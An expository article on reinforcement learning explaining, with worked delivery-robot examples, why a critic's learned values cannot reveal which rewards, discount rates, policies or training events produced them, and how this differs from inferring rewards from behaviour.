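# Why a learned value function does not reveal which rewards produced it

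## What does a critic's value tell us, and what would count as its source?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Many such programs contain a critic, a trained function that takes a description of the current situation and returns one number estimating how much reward will follow. Engineers use critics to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food and drink.

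A critic's value is a forecast of total reward. Even a perfect forecast can leave unclear which situations give the reward, how far away it is, what kind of reward it is, and which moments in training produced the value. Whether someone can recover any of these from the value depends partly on mathematics and partly on how learning algorithms store what they learn.

A critic usually works with an actor. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field's methods, explains that the actor selects the actions, the critic estimates their value, and the actor uses the critic's error signal to improve.

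### States, rewards and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The model also assumes, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, that the agent's observation reveals the state, which real sensors often fail to do.

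The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step brings a reward, possibly zero. A reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Classical reinforcement learning uses a single discount rate, as Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*.

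The state value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward when the agent follows policy π. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and then follows π.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a hallway, a storeroom and a dock. From the hallway it can go straight to the dock or through the storeroom, and its policy picks each route half the time. The storeroom leads only to the dock. The dock gives a reward of 10, and then the run ends. The other two rooms give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

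| State | Immediate reward | What comes next | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 10 | end of run | 10 |
| Storeroom | 0 | dock | 9 |
| Hallway | 0 | dock or storeroom, half the time each | 8.55 |

The hallway's value is an average of two action values. Going straight to the dock has Q = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going by the storeroom has Q = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A policy that always took the direct route would raise the hallway's value to 9 without changing any reward, so V depends on the robot's policy as well as its location. V is also less useful than Q for choosing actions. With Q, the robot can pick the action with the larger value, but with V it also needs a model of where each action leads.

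### The Bellman equation

All three values in the table obey one rule, which comes from splitting the future into the next reward and everything after it. Write the rewards along a run as R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. Their discounted sum is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …).

The bracket on the right is the discounted sum as it stands one step later, from the next state. Taking expectations on both sides gives

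V(s) = r_π(s) + γ Σ P_π(s'|s) V(s'),

where the sum runs over possible next states. Here r_π(s) is the policy-averaged reward, the expected immediate reward in s when actions follow π, and P_π is the dynamics averaged over the policy's actions in the same way. For all states at once, the equation is V = r_π + γP_πV. In words, a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. For the hallway that is 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 9) = 8.55.

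This is the Bellman equation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Richard Bellman's 1957 work on sequential decisions. If the rewards, dynamics, policy and a discount rate below 1 are fixed, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation, but many different combinations of these can produce the same values.

In the equation, the immediate reward r_π(s) is the state's terminal value, its worth as an end in itself. The discounted remainder is its instrumental value, its worth as a means to later reward. The dock's value of 10 is entirely terminal and the storeroom's value of 9 is entirely instrumental, but the critic outputs only the sum of the two terms. It would also output 9 for a storeroom that gave an immediate reward of 9 and ended the run.

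That split is the main reason people ask where a critic's values came from. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, want to know whether a trained agent treats means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Her choice fits both explanations, but an AI assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

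Their example concerns a machine's interpretation of a human, but the same doubt arises about the machine's own critic. In online discussions of brain-like AI, some alignment writers suspect that this kind of learner has no built-in distinction between valuing a state for itself and valuing it for what it leads to. For example, a person who first picks up a phone to read something may later pick it up with nothing in mind to read. If an agent first scored a state highly because it predicted something else, it matters whether the agent would keep seeking that state when it no longer led there. Confusing the two kinds of value can do serious harm.

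"Terminal" here means only that training rewards the state directly. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers often reward a mere means because doing so speeds up learning, so even a complete list of rewards may not match what the designers care about.

### What one update does

A critic has to learn its values because the agent observes individual rewards but not the expected total of future rewards. One way to learn them, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until a run ends, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and move that state's estimate toward the sum.

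*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents temporal-difference (TD) learning as a bridge between Monte Carlo learning and dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate values from known dynamics. TD learns from sampled experience without a model of the environment, as Monte Carlo does, but it updates estimates from other estimates, as dynamic programming does. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets TD update its estimates before an episode ends.

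*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, sets out the simplest version. The agent leaves state s, receives a reward R and arrives in s'. The algorithm looks up its current estimate for s' and forms a target, R + γV(s'). It subtracts the old estimate for s, which gives the TD error:

δ = R + γV(s') − V(s).

Then it moves the old estimate part of the way toward the target, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where the step size α sets how far.

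Suppose the robot's critic begins with an estimate of zero for every room, α is ½, and each run starts in the storeroom. On the first run, the robot moves to the dock and receives no reward for that step. The dock's estimate is still zero, so the storeroom's error is zero and its estimate doesn't change. The robot then receives a reward of 10 at the dock, and the dock's estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the storeroom's target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, and the dock's rises to 7.5. After the third run, the storeroom's estimate is 4.5 and the dock's is 8.75. With more runs, they approach 9 and 10.

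In the second run, the storeroom's estimate rose although the robot received no reward on that step. The algorithm used only a reward of 0, a discount rate of 0.9, the storeroom's old estimate of 0 and the neighbouring dock's estimate of 5. That 5 was half of a real reward. If the programmer had instead started the dock's estimate at 5, the storeroom's first update would have been exactly the same, even before the robot had received any reward at the dock. The update uses the dock's estimate without any record of where it came from, and the next update uses the storeroom's estimate in the same way to change the hallway's.

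The textbook chapter's example is a drive home, with minutes in place of rewards and no discounting. A commuter leaves the highway 20 minutes into the trip, expecting 15 more. Ten minutes later, behind a slow truck, the commuter expects another 10. The TD target for the highway exit is therefore 10 + 10 = 20, which is 5 more than the original estimate. With a step size of ½, the estimate rises to 17.5 while the commuter is still on the road. The drive from the exit actually takes 23 minutes, so a Monte Carlo learner with the same step size raises the estimate from 15 to 19 after the commuter gets home.

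Neither method stores the truck, because both reduce the journey to one number. However, the Monte Carlo learner has the complete journey available when it computes the correction, while a one-step TD learner has only one measured stretch of road and an estimate of the rest at each update. Sutton, who formalised TD learning in 1988, traces its best-known early use to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which corrected its score for each position using the score of the position that followed.

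Animal experiments suggest how this loss shows up in behaviour. Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) draws on studies in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then enter a food magazine for a pellet. The experimenters then made the pellets less appealing, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and tested the lever without delivering food, so that the rats could learn nothing new about it. Moderately trained rats pressed less, but rats with long training on one lever and one food kept pressing.

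Daw and colleagues attribute the persistence to what they call caching. The animal stores a single number for each action's long-run worth, and such numbers are "divorced from the outcomes themselves". In their diagram of the task, pressing the lever at the start and entering the magazine once food has dropped both have a cached value of 1. The alternative is to search forward through a model of the task, which would turn up the spoiled pellet. They propose that the brain has both systems, because caching alone would not explain why rats with equally long training on two actions and two foods did respond to the change. The experiments therefore fit the claim that a stored number, by itself, has no link to the outcome behind it, but they do not show that animals in general lose track of where value comes from.

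### Three meanings of "source"

The question "where did the storeroom's 9 come from?" has at least three reasonable answers.

The source of a value may mean the source state, where reward arrives, which here is the dock. This is the sense that matters for means and ends, because it separates the state where reward arrives from the states that lead there.

The source of a value could mean the reward channel it came from. Designers often add several reward signals into one total. Suppose the dock's reward of 10 is 7 for recharging and 3 for delivering a parcel. The storeroom's value of 9 is then 6.3 from expected recharging and 2.7 from expected delivery. If the designers had chosen 2 and 8 instead, a critic trained on the total would still assign the storeroom 9. Even someone who knew that the reward arrives at the dock couldn't tell from the critic's value what the reward was for.

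The source of a value could also mean the training events that set it: the rewards received, the order of the updates, and the starting weights. The textbook algorithm allows arbitrary starting estimates for every state except the end state, whose value is zero. With a step size of ½, each visit to the dock halves the remaining contribution of its starting estimate, so about 3 per cent is left after five visits. In a table, where every state has its own entry, long training makes the effect of the starting estimates negligible. A neural network shares its weights among states, so a reward in one room can change the estimate for a room the robot has never entered.

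The answers can differ. If the engineers set the dock's reward to zero after training and do not run the robot again, the critic still gives the storeroom a value of 9. No state now gives a reward, so the value has no source state under the present rewards, but it can still be traced to the training events that produced it.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

After three runs, the critic estimates the storeroom's value at 4.5, but the true value is 9. This error comes from too little data, and more runs will correct it. But even if the estimate were exactly 9, we could not tell from it whether the storeroom gives a reward of 9 itself or leads to the dock.

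In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" for what an observer could determine from unlimited observations. His main example is a market in which economists see only prices and quantities, each pair lying where a demand line crosses a supply line. He imagines a prankster who knows both true equations, mixes two-thirds of the demand equation with one-third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the fake one. Without further assumptions about the market's random shifts, no amount of price and quantity data can distinguish the fake demand equation from the true one.

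More price data would not help the economist, but knowing that rainfall affects supply and has no direct effect on demand would. The prankster's mixture puts rainfall into the demand equation, where it does not belong, so the economist can detect the mixture and recover true demand. The economist still cannot recover the supply equation. If rainfall turns out not to affect supply, the economist cannot recover the demand equation either. What an observer can identify thus depends on the question, the extra information and whether the assumptions behind that information hold.

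*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability in a way that fits critics well. The definition starts with the set of all possible full accounts, which for a critic each consist of an environment, a policy, a reward function with its channels, a discount rate and a training history. One function, λ, maps each account to what the observer has, here the critic's table of values. Another, θ, maps each account to what the observer wants to learn, such as the source state. Then θ is identifiable at a given table if every account that produces the table gives the same θ.

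Two accounts that share a table but differ in θ are enough to show that θ is not identifiable, and the two storerooms are such a pair. But to measure how much remains unknown, we need the whole set of answers compatible with the table and the assumptions, which Basse and Bojinov call the identification region. This set might contain two answers or infinitely many.

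## How many rewards, discount rates and policies fit the same values?

For a critic's values the set contains infinitely many answers, and one rearrangement of the Bellman equation produces all of them. Take V = r_π + γP_πV and move the last term to the other side:

r_π = V − γP_πV = (I − γP_π)V.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. For a single state, the immediate reward is the state's value minus the discounted average value of the states that come next.

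The recipe works with any dynamics, any policy and any discount rate below 1, even if they don't match the system that produced the critic. We can make up all three, substitute the critic's values for V, and compute a reward for every state.

### Why every choice works

We still have to check that the invented system would really have the values V. The computed reward and V satisfy the Bellman equation together, because that is how we computed the reward. But perhaps some other list of values, W, satisfies the same equation, and W is the correct one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

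V − W = γP_π(V − W).

Let d be the largest gap between V and W at any state. P_π only averages over next states, so it cannot produce a gap larger than d, and multiplying by γ reduces the gap to at most γd. So d is at most γd, and because γ is below 1, d must be 0. V and W are therefore equal, and V is the invented system's value function. The recipe gives only one number per state, so no other policy-averaged reward would produce V with the same γ and P_π.

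For any value function V, and any choice of environment dynamics P, policy π and discount rate γ below 1, exactly one policy-averaged reward yields V. So a critic's values alone cannot rule out any environment dynamics, policy or discount rate below 1.

The proof is elementary algebra, and specialists know the result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the one-to-one match between value functions and state rewards as a step in a longer argument. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the same fact for action values in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, and also derive it from γ < 1.

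In any environment, any list of numbers gives the exact values of some reward function. This includes the outputs of an untrained neural network. So finding a reward function that fits a critic perfectly is no evidence that training used that reward.

### One chain, five explanations

Suppose the delivery robot always goes from the hallway (A) to the storeroom (B) to the dock (C), and the run ends after C. The critic's values for the three rooms are 8.1, 9 and 10. The table shows the results of applying the recipe with four discount rates, and then with a different policy at A. The last column gives the value A would have if the engineers removed C's reward and left the other rewards unchanged.

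| γ | From A the robot goes | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | V(A) without C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | to B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | to B | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | to B | 3.6 | 4 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | to B | −0.81 | −0.9 | 10 | −1.70 |
| 0.9 | half the time to B, half to C | −0.45 | 0 | 10 | −0.45 |

The first row is the familiar case, in which the dock is the only end in itself. At γ = 0, every room is an end in itself, and later rewards don't count. At γ = 0.5, the hallway is both an end and a means, because 3.6 of its value of 8.1 is its own reward and the other 4.5 comes from the storeroom. At γ = 0.99, the hallway and storeroom have slightly negative rewards, and their values are high only because the robot reaches the dock through them.

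The last row keeps γ at 0.9 and changes only what the robot does in the hallway. If the robot goes straight to the dock half the time, a hallway with no reward of its own would have a value of 8.55, as before. The critic's value for the hallway is only 8.1, so being there must carry a reward of −0.45.

All five explanations give the same values today. But as the last column shows, once the engineers remove the dock's reward, the hallway's value ranges from −1.70 to 8.1 depending on the explanation. The critic's 8.1 is therefore no help in deciding whether the robot should still go there.

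If the discount rate γ goes up by some amount, the values stay the same as long as the reward in each state goes down by that amount times the average value of the next state. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore lowers the hallway's reward by 0.09 × 9 = 0.81. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a conversion of this kind in a proof to build two rewards that have the same values at two different discount rates. Most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour take the discount rate as given, but Xu and colleagues treat it as unknown and count a reward as a candidate if it fits at at least one discount rate.

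### Environments and policies that no value can separate

The chain itself is also an assumption. With γ still at 0.9 and the rewards at 0, 0 and 10, suppose the robot takes a one-step shortcut from the hallway to the dock. The shortcut works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot breaks down and the run ends. The average value of what comes next is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, the same as the storeroom's value, so the hallway's value is still 8.1, as it was on the safe two-step route.

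If the robot instead stays at the dock forever, the reward there is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 per step. A critic's value of 10 could therefore come from a single reward of 10 or from a reward of 1 at every step forever.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. In a maze where each move's outcome is certain and only the goal gives a reward, the best achievable value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps from there to the goal. Action values then show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to, even though the reward and the discount rate are known.

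Some engineers make use of the fact that many environments share the same values. This can be an advantage for planning, and is a problem only for someone trying to infer the rewards from the values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) calls a model of rewards and dynamics "value equivalent" to the real environment if both produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A program that plans with such a model can ignore anything irrelevant to its task. The paper cites earlier work in which models trained this way could outperform conventional models of the same capacity.

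We may be unable to identify the policy even when we know everything else. Suppose the hallway has three exits and γ is 0.9. Two exits lead to the storeroom and the dock without a penalty, and their action values are 8.1 and 9, as before. The third also leads to the storeroom but has a penalty of 0.9, so its action value is 7.2. A robot that always takes the penalty-free exit to the storeroom has a hallway value of 8.1. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the best and worst exits has the same hallway value, because 9 and 7.2 average to 8.1.

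Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the shape formed by the values of all possible policies when the rewards, dynamics and discount rate are fixed. If we plot the value of each state on its own axis, these values fill a flat-sided figure that may have dents and may cross itself. Where it crosses itself, two policies can behave differently in every state and still have exactly the same values.

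### Counting what remains free

So far the reward has been an average over the policy's actions, but designers usually set a separate reward for each action. Suppose the storeroom has two doors to the dock, and the robot uses each half the time. If the left door gives a reward of 5 and the right door −5, the average is 0, so at γ = 0.9 the storeroom's value is still 9. Rewards of 500 and −500 would also leave it at 9.

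With n states and m actions in each, a reward function has nm numbers. Once we choose P, π and γ, the critic's values fix one weighted average of the action rewards in each state. This gives n equations, and none is redundant because no two involve the same reward. They leave nm − n = n(m − 1) numbers free. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, 9,000 of the 10,000 numbers are free.

This count treats the environment, policy and discount rate as known. If they are unknown too, an environment with three rooms and two actions per room has 28 unknowns: 6 action rewards, 3 free numbers in the policy (one per room), 1 discount rate and 18 free numbers in the dynamics. The dynamics have 18 because each of the 6 room-and-action pairs can lead to any of the three rooms or to the end of the run, which leaves 3 free probabilities per pair. The critic provides only three numbers. Both counts are elementary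 algebra.

A reward can also depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action in the hallway leads to the storeroom or the dock with equal chances. Adding 2 to the reward for arriving in the storeroom and subtracting 2 from the reward for arriving at the dock would change no values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even a complete table of action values, in a known environment, leaves this kind of freedom. They also show that anything calculated from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous. State values are averages of action values, so they leave at least as much freedom. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a reward function of this kind has 10 million numbers, and the critic's values fix only 1,000 averages of them. If the designers added the reward up from two channels,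 there is one more free number for each of those 10 million rewards.

A critic that outputs action values would reveal more about the rewards in the two-door example. It would give 14 for the left door and 4 for the right, so anyone who knew the rest of the system could calculate the hidden rewards. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves that for a fixed policy, action values and action rewards correspond one to one. The paper uses this result to train a program that learns action values from people's preferences between behaviours and calculates the rewards from those values, without training a separate reward model.

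But action values do not remove the freedom to choose the environment or the discount rate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards shape the behaviour of language models, starts from any continuous function Q of states and actions and defines the reward

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s',a')],

where the maximum is over the next action a'. Under that reward, Q is exactly the table of best achievable action values. The construction takes the dynamics and γ as given and works for any choice of them, so no table of action values can rule out a discount rate either.

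### Does it help to know that the policy is optimal?

The two doors have a weakness as an explanation, because a robot that maximised its reward would always use the left door and never lose 5 by using the right one. If we know that the policy is optimal, we can reject those rewards, but we still cannot reject any policy, environment or discount rate.

To see why, choose any P and any γ below 1, and set the reward for each action to

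r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')],

where the average is over the states that action a can lead to. The action value is this reward plus γE[V(s')], which comes to V(s). Every action in a state therefore has the same action value, no action is better than any other, and every policy is optimal with the values V. In the robot's case, at γ = 0.9, moving from the hallway to the storeroom gives a reward of 0, and moving straight to the dock gives 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. The charge for the direct route exactly cancels its advantage.

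The same reward also comes from potential shaping, a standard way of adding hints to a reward. A designer picks a function Φ of states and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Skalse and colleagues show that this lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), whatever the policy. If the reward starts at zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero in every state. Shaping with Φ = −V then gives every policy the same value function, V.

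Rewards that don't make every policy optimal can also produce the same values. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Each has the form above, with an optional penalty of any size on actions the policy never takes. If the robot never goes straight from the hallway to the dock, the reward for doing so could be −0.9, −5 or −100, and the critic's state values would be the same. Xu and colleagues derive the same form without fixing the discount rate.

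A policy that always takes one particular action in each state leaves m − 1 actions untaken per state, so there are n(m − 1) penalties to choose, the same count as before. Knowing that the policy is optimal limits each free number to one side of a threshold but does not remove any of them.

But if a policy has some chance of taking every action, there are no untaken actions to penalise, so only one reward makes it optimal with the values V once we choose P and γ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably and therefore try every action now and then. In a given environment, whatever values we pair with such a policy, exactly one reward fits both.

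Cao and colleagues start from the policy, which supplies n(m − 1) of the reward's nm numbers. The remaining n are the values. Someone who has only a critic knows those n values but lacks the n(m − 1) numbers of the policy. Each possible policy gives one reward, but they cannot tell which policy is right.

### What a few weak facts exclude

The values do exclude some rewards. If the highest value is positive, the state that has it must give a positive reward, because the next state is worth no more and discounting makes it worth less. In the robot's case, that state is the dock. If we allow every environment, policy and discount rate, the dock's reward could be anything above 0 and up to 10, the storeroom's anything above −1 and up to 9, and the hallway's anything above −1.9 and up to 8.1. So we can conclude from the values alone that the dock gives a positive reward, but not that the storeroom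 or the hallway does.

Knowing that no reward is negative helps a little. If we also knew that the robot follows the chain from A to B to C, the discount rate could be at most 0.9, because any higher rate would make the rewards in the hallway and storeroom negative. Without knowing the chain, we can't rule out any discount rate, because the robot might stay forever in whichever room it starts in. The reward in each room would then be (1 − γ)V, which is positive here for every γ below 1.

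A limit on the size of rewards excludes more. Suppose we know that no reward is larger than R in either direction, and let M be the largest value in size. That value is one reward plus a discounted average of other values, so M is at most R + γM. Rearranging gives

γ ≥ 1 − R/M.

If rewards are at most 1 and some state has a value of 100, the discount rate γ is at least 0.99. At 0.98, even a reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to only 50. Without more information, this bound can't be tightened. If a robot stays forever in a room with a value of 100, its reward is 100(1 − γ) per step, which is at most 1 for every discount rate the bound allows.

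If rewards are limited to 1, the robot's values of 8.1, 9 and 10 require a discount rate of at least 0.9. If we learned that the rate was exactly 0.9, the dock would have to give the maximum reward of 1 at every step and the robot would have to stay there forever, because nothing else could add up to 10. The other two rooms could still be only means of reaching the dock, with rewards of 0. They could also be ends in themselves, where the robot stays forever and collects 0.81 per step in the hallway or 0.9 in the storeroom.

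## How does this differ from inferring rewards from behaviour?

An agent's actions, like its critic's values, are evidence about its rewards, and researchers have worked with actions for much longer. Inferring a reward function from actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. It has its own ambiguity, which is easy to mistake for the ambiguity in the critic's values.

### What actions leave open

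Cao and colleagues trace the question to 1964, when Kalman asked whether the costs that a controller minimises can be worked out by watching it behave optimally. In the 1970s, economists took up the similar problem of recovering people's preferences from their choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning and already observed that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

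In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they call degeneracy. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good.

If rewards depend only on the state, actions reveal very little about them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides by Oh, derives the condition for a policy to be optimal in this case. The agent collects the current state's reward whatever it does, so the best action is the one with the highest average value over next states. If the delivery robot always goes straight from the hallway to the dock, we learn only that the dock's value is at least as high as the storeroom's. The critic gives us both values, 10 and 9. Doubling every reward would double those values but wouldn't change the robot's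 route.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, which a computer can find efficiently. This gives a single answer, but it may be wrong. If we limit the reward in each room to between −10 and 10, the direct route wins by the widest margin when the dock gives 10 and the storeroom gives −10. But the storeroom's real reward is 0, and nothing the robot did suggests a penalty there.

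### Shaping changes values but not behaviour

Potential shaping causes much of the confusion between the two ambiguities. Designers use it to guide an agent because other added rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can walk back from the storeroom to the hallway, and a designer adds a reward of 2 each time it enters the storeroom. At γ = 0.9, walking in and out forever is worth about 10.5, while passing through once on the way to the dock is worth 10.1, so the best policy never reaches the dock.

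Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known bugs of this sort to added rewards that do not come from a potential. Their remedy is potential shaping, with a function Φ based, for example, on distance to the goal. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s), discounted like any other reward, sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

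Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with its neighbour. The total depends only on where the run starts, so shaping changes the return of every route from a given state by the same amount. The robot gains nothing by walking in circles, because leaving a state cancels the shaping reward it received for entering.

In the original building, suppose the designer sets Φ to 2 in the hallway, 4 in the storeroom and 6 at the dock, and to 0 once the run ends. Moving from the hallway to the dock now earns 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the dock's reward falls from 10 to 4.

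| | Φ | Value before shaping | Value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, going straight to the dock | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Hallway, going through the storeroom | 2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Storeroom | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Dock | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The direct route still beats the detour by 0.9, so the robot should behave exactly as before. But the dock now has the lowest value of the three rooms instead of the highest, because the robot collects much of the reward on its way there.

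Potential shaping therefore creates ambiguity when rewards are inferred from an optimal policy, but not when they are inferred from a critic. Someone who watches an optimal robot cannot tell whether the designer shaped its rewards. However, a critic trained on the shaped rewards learns V − Φ instead of V, and the two are equal only if Φ is zero everywhere. The previous section used this change in values to construct a reward that fits any chosen values.

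The storeroom with two doors is an example of the opposite case. If a robot uses both doors equally, its critic cannot distinguish rewards of 5 and −5 from rewards of 0 and 0, but someone watching a robot trained to maximise those rewards could tell the two cases apart.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. Cao and colleagues point out that shaping still does not account for all the rewards consistent with an agent's behaviour. In a single known environment, other changes to the reward can also preserve the optimal policy, such as a larger penalty on an action the agent already avoids.

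### Adding values to behaviour

The behaviour of an agent that always takes its best action doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. Behaviour reveals more when the agent sometimes takes those other actions, because how often it takes each action depends on the differences in value.

Cao and colleagues study a standard model of such an agent. Besides its reward, the agent earns a bonus of −λ log π(a|s) for each action, where the logarithm is natural and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Rare actions earn more, so the agent has a reason to be unpredictable. The average bonus in a state is λ times the entropy of the policy there, a measure of its randomness, and researchers call the behaviour entropy-regularised. The best policy for such an agent is

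π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where V includes the agent's expected bonuses and Q includes those from the next state onward. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing Q(s,a) as R(s,a) + γE[V(s')] and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

This is the formula in their Theorem 1. Given the dynamics, γ, λ and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, for any function V exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and V its value function. The formula gives that reward. The proof also has to show that the same reward cannot have a different value function, which follows from discounting, as it did for ordinary values.

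Suppose λ is 1, γ is 0.9, and the robot goes from the hallway to the storeroom a quarter of the time and to the dock three-quarters of the time. The table shows the formula's results for three choices of V.

| Values chosen for hallway, storeroom, dock | Reward for hallway to storeroom | Reward for hallway to dock | Reward in storeroom | Reward at dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.39 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 |
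| 8.1, 9, 10 | −1.39 | −1.19 | 0 | 10 |
| 5, 10, 0 | −5.39 | 4.71 | 10 | 0 |

All three sets of rewards produce the same behaviour. With values of 8.1, 9 and 10, the robot heads for the dock because of the reward there. With values of 5, 10 and 0, the dock has no value, and the robot usually goes there, but only because the move itself gives a reward of 4.71. When all the values are zero, neither destination matters, and the robot chooses the exit where it loses less.

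Any method that infers a single reward from behaviour has to pick a row, explicitly or implicitly. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect assumes a constant value function, as in the row of zeros. This treats the agent as short-sighted, as if it wanted each thing it chose for its own sake.

The choice of row matters once the building changes. Suppose the door from the storeroom to the dock jams, so any run that enters the storeroom ends there. Under the rewards in the rows for 0, 0, 0 and for 5, 10, 0, a robot that adapts to the change still goes to the storeroom in a quarter of its runs. Under the rewards in the row for 8.1, 9, 10, it goes there in about one run in 10,000. Cao and colleagues compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to what people will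 do under a new policy, because people adapt their decisions to it.

In the earlier example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the policy supplies 9,000 of the reward's 10,000 numbers, because the ten probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The critic supplies the other 1,000.

Behaviour thus supplies far more numbers, but not the ones needed to tell whether the dock is an end, a means or neither. Someone who has both the robot's behaviour and the values 8.1, 9 and 10 can pick out the right row of the table. An ordinary critic leaves out the bonuses for unpredictability, so it would give the hallway 7.54 instead of 8.1. This is easy to correct, because the bonuses depend only on the policy, the dynamics, γ and λ. Cao and colleagues also show that behaviour under a second discount rate or in a second environment can often supply the missing information instead of the critic, up to a constant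 added to every reward.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses its actions as the model describes. If a programmer told the robot to choose between the storeroom's two doors by tossing a coin, the equal frequencies would give no information about the rewards. The policy and values together would then determine only the average reward over the two doors, so rewards of 5 and −5 would again fit as well as 0 and 0.

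### Which evidence is more ambiguous?

Skalse and colleagues give a general method for comparing sources of evidence about rewards, which groups together all the rewards that would produce identical data from a given source. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. This is always true when an observer could calculate the second source's data from the first's.

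For action values in a known environment, the Bellman equation gives

E[R(s,a,s')] = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a')],

where the averages are over the next state s' and the next action a'. Everything on the right is known, so Q fixes the expected reward of each action. It fixes nothing else about the reward, because the equation contains nothing else. Besides the freedom to shift reward between possible next states, a designer could attach any reward at all to a move that never happens.

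State values come below action values in this ordering, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* places them there in the case of the best achievable values. To find exactly what V adds to the ambiguity, we can average both sides of the last equation over the policy's actions:

Σ π(a|s) E[R(s,a,s')] = V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Here the sum is over the actions in s, and the average on the right is over the next state when the agent follows π. V fixes only one average reward per state, so a designer can move reward between actions, as well as between next states, without changing V. If a state has at least two actions, V therefore leaves the rewards strictly more ambiguous than Q does. If rewards depend only on the state, they can't be moved this way, and V and Q are equally informative about them.

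The next table compares these results with what Skalse and colleagues prove about behaviour. The comparison assumes that the environment and discount rate are known and, for state values, that the policy is also known.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Action values | Any that keep the expected reward of each action |
| State values | Any that keep the expected reward averaged over the policy's actions |
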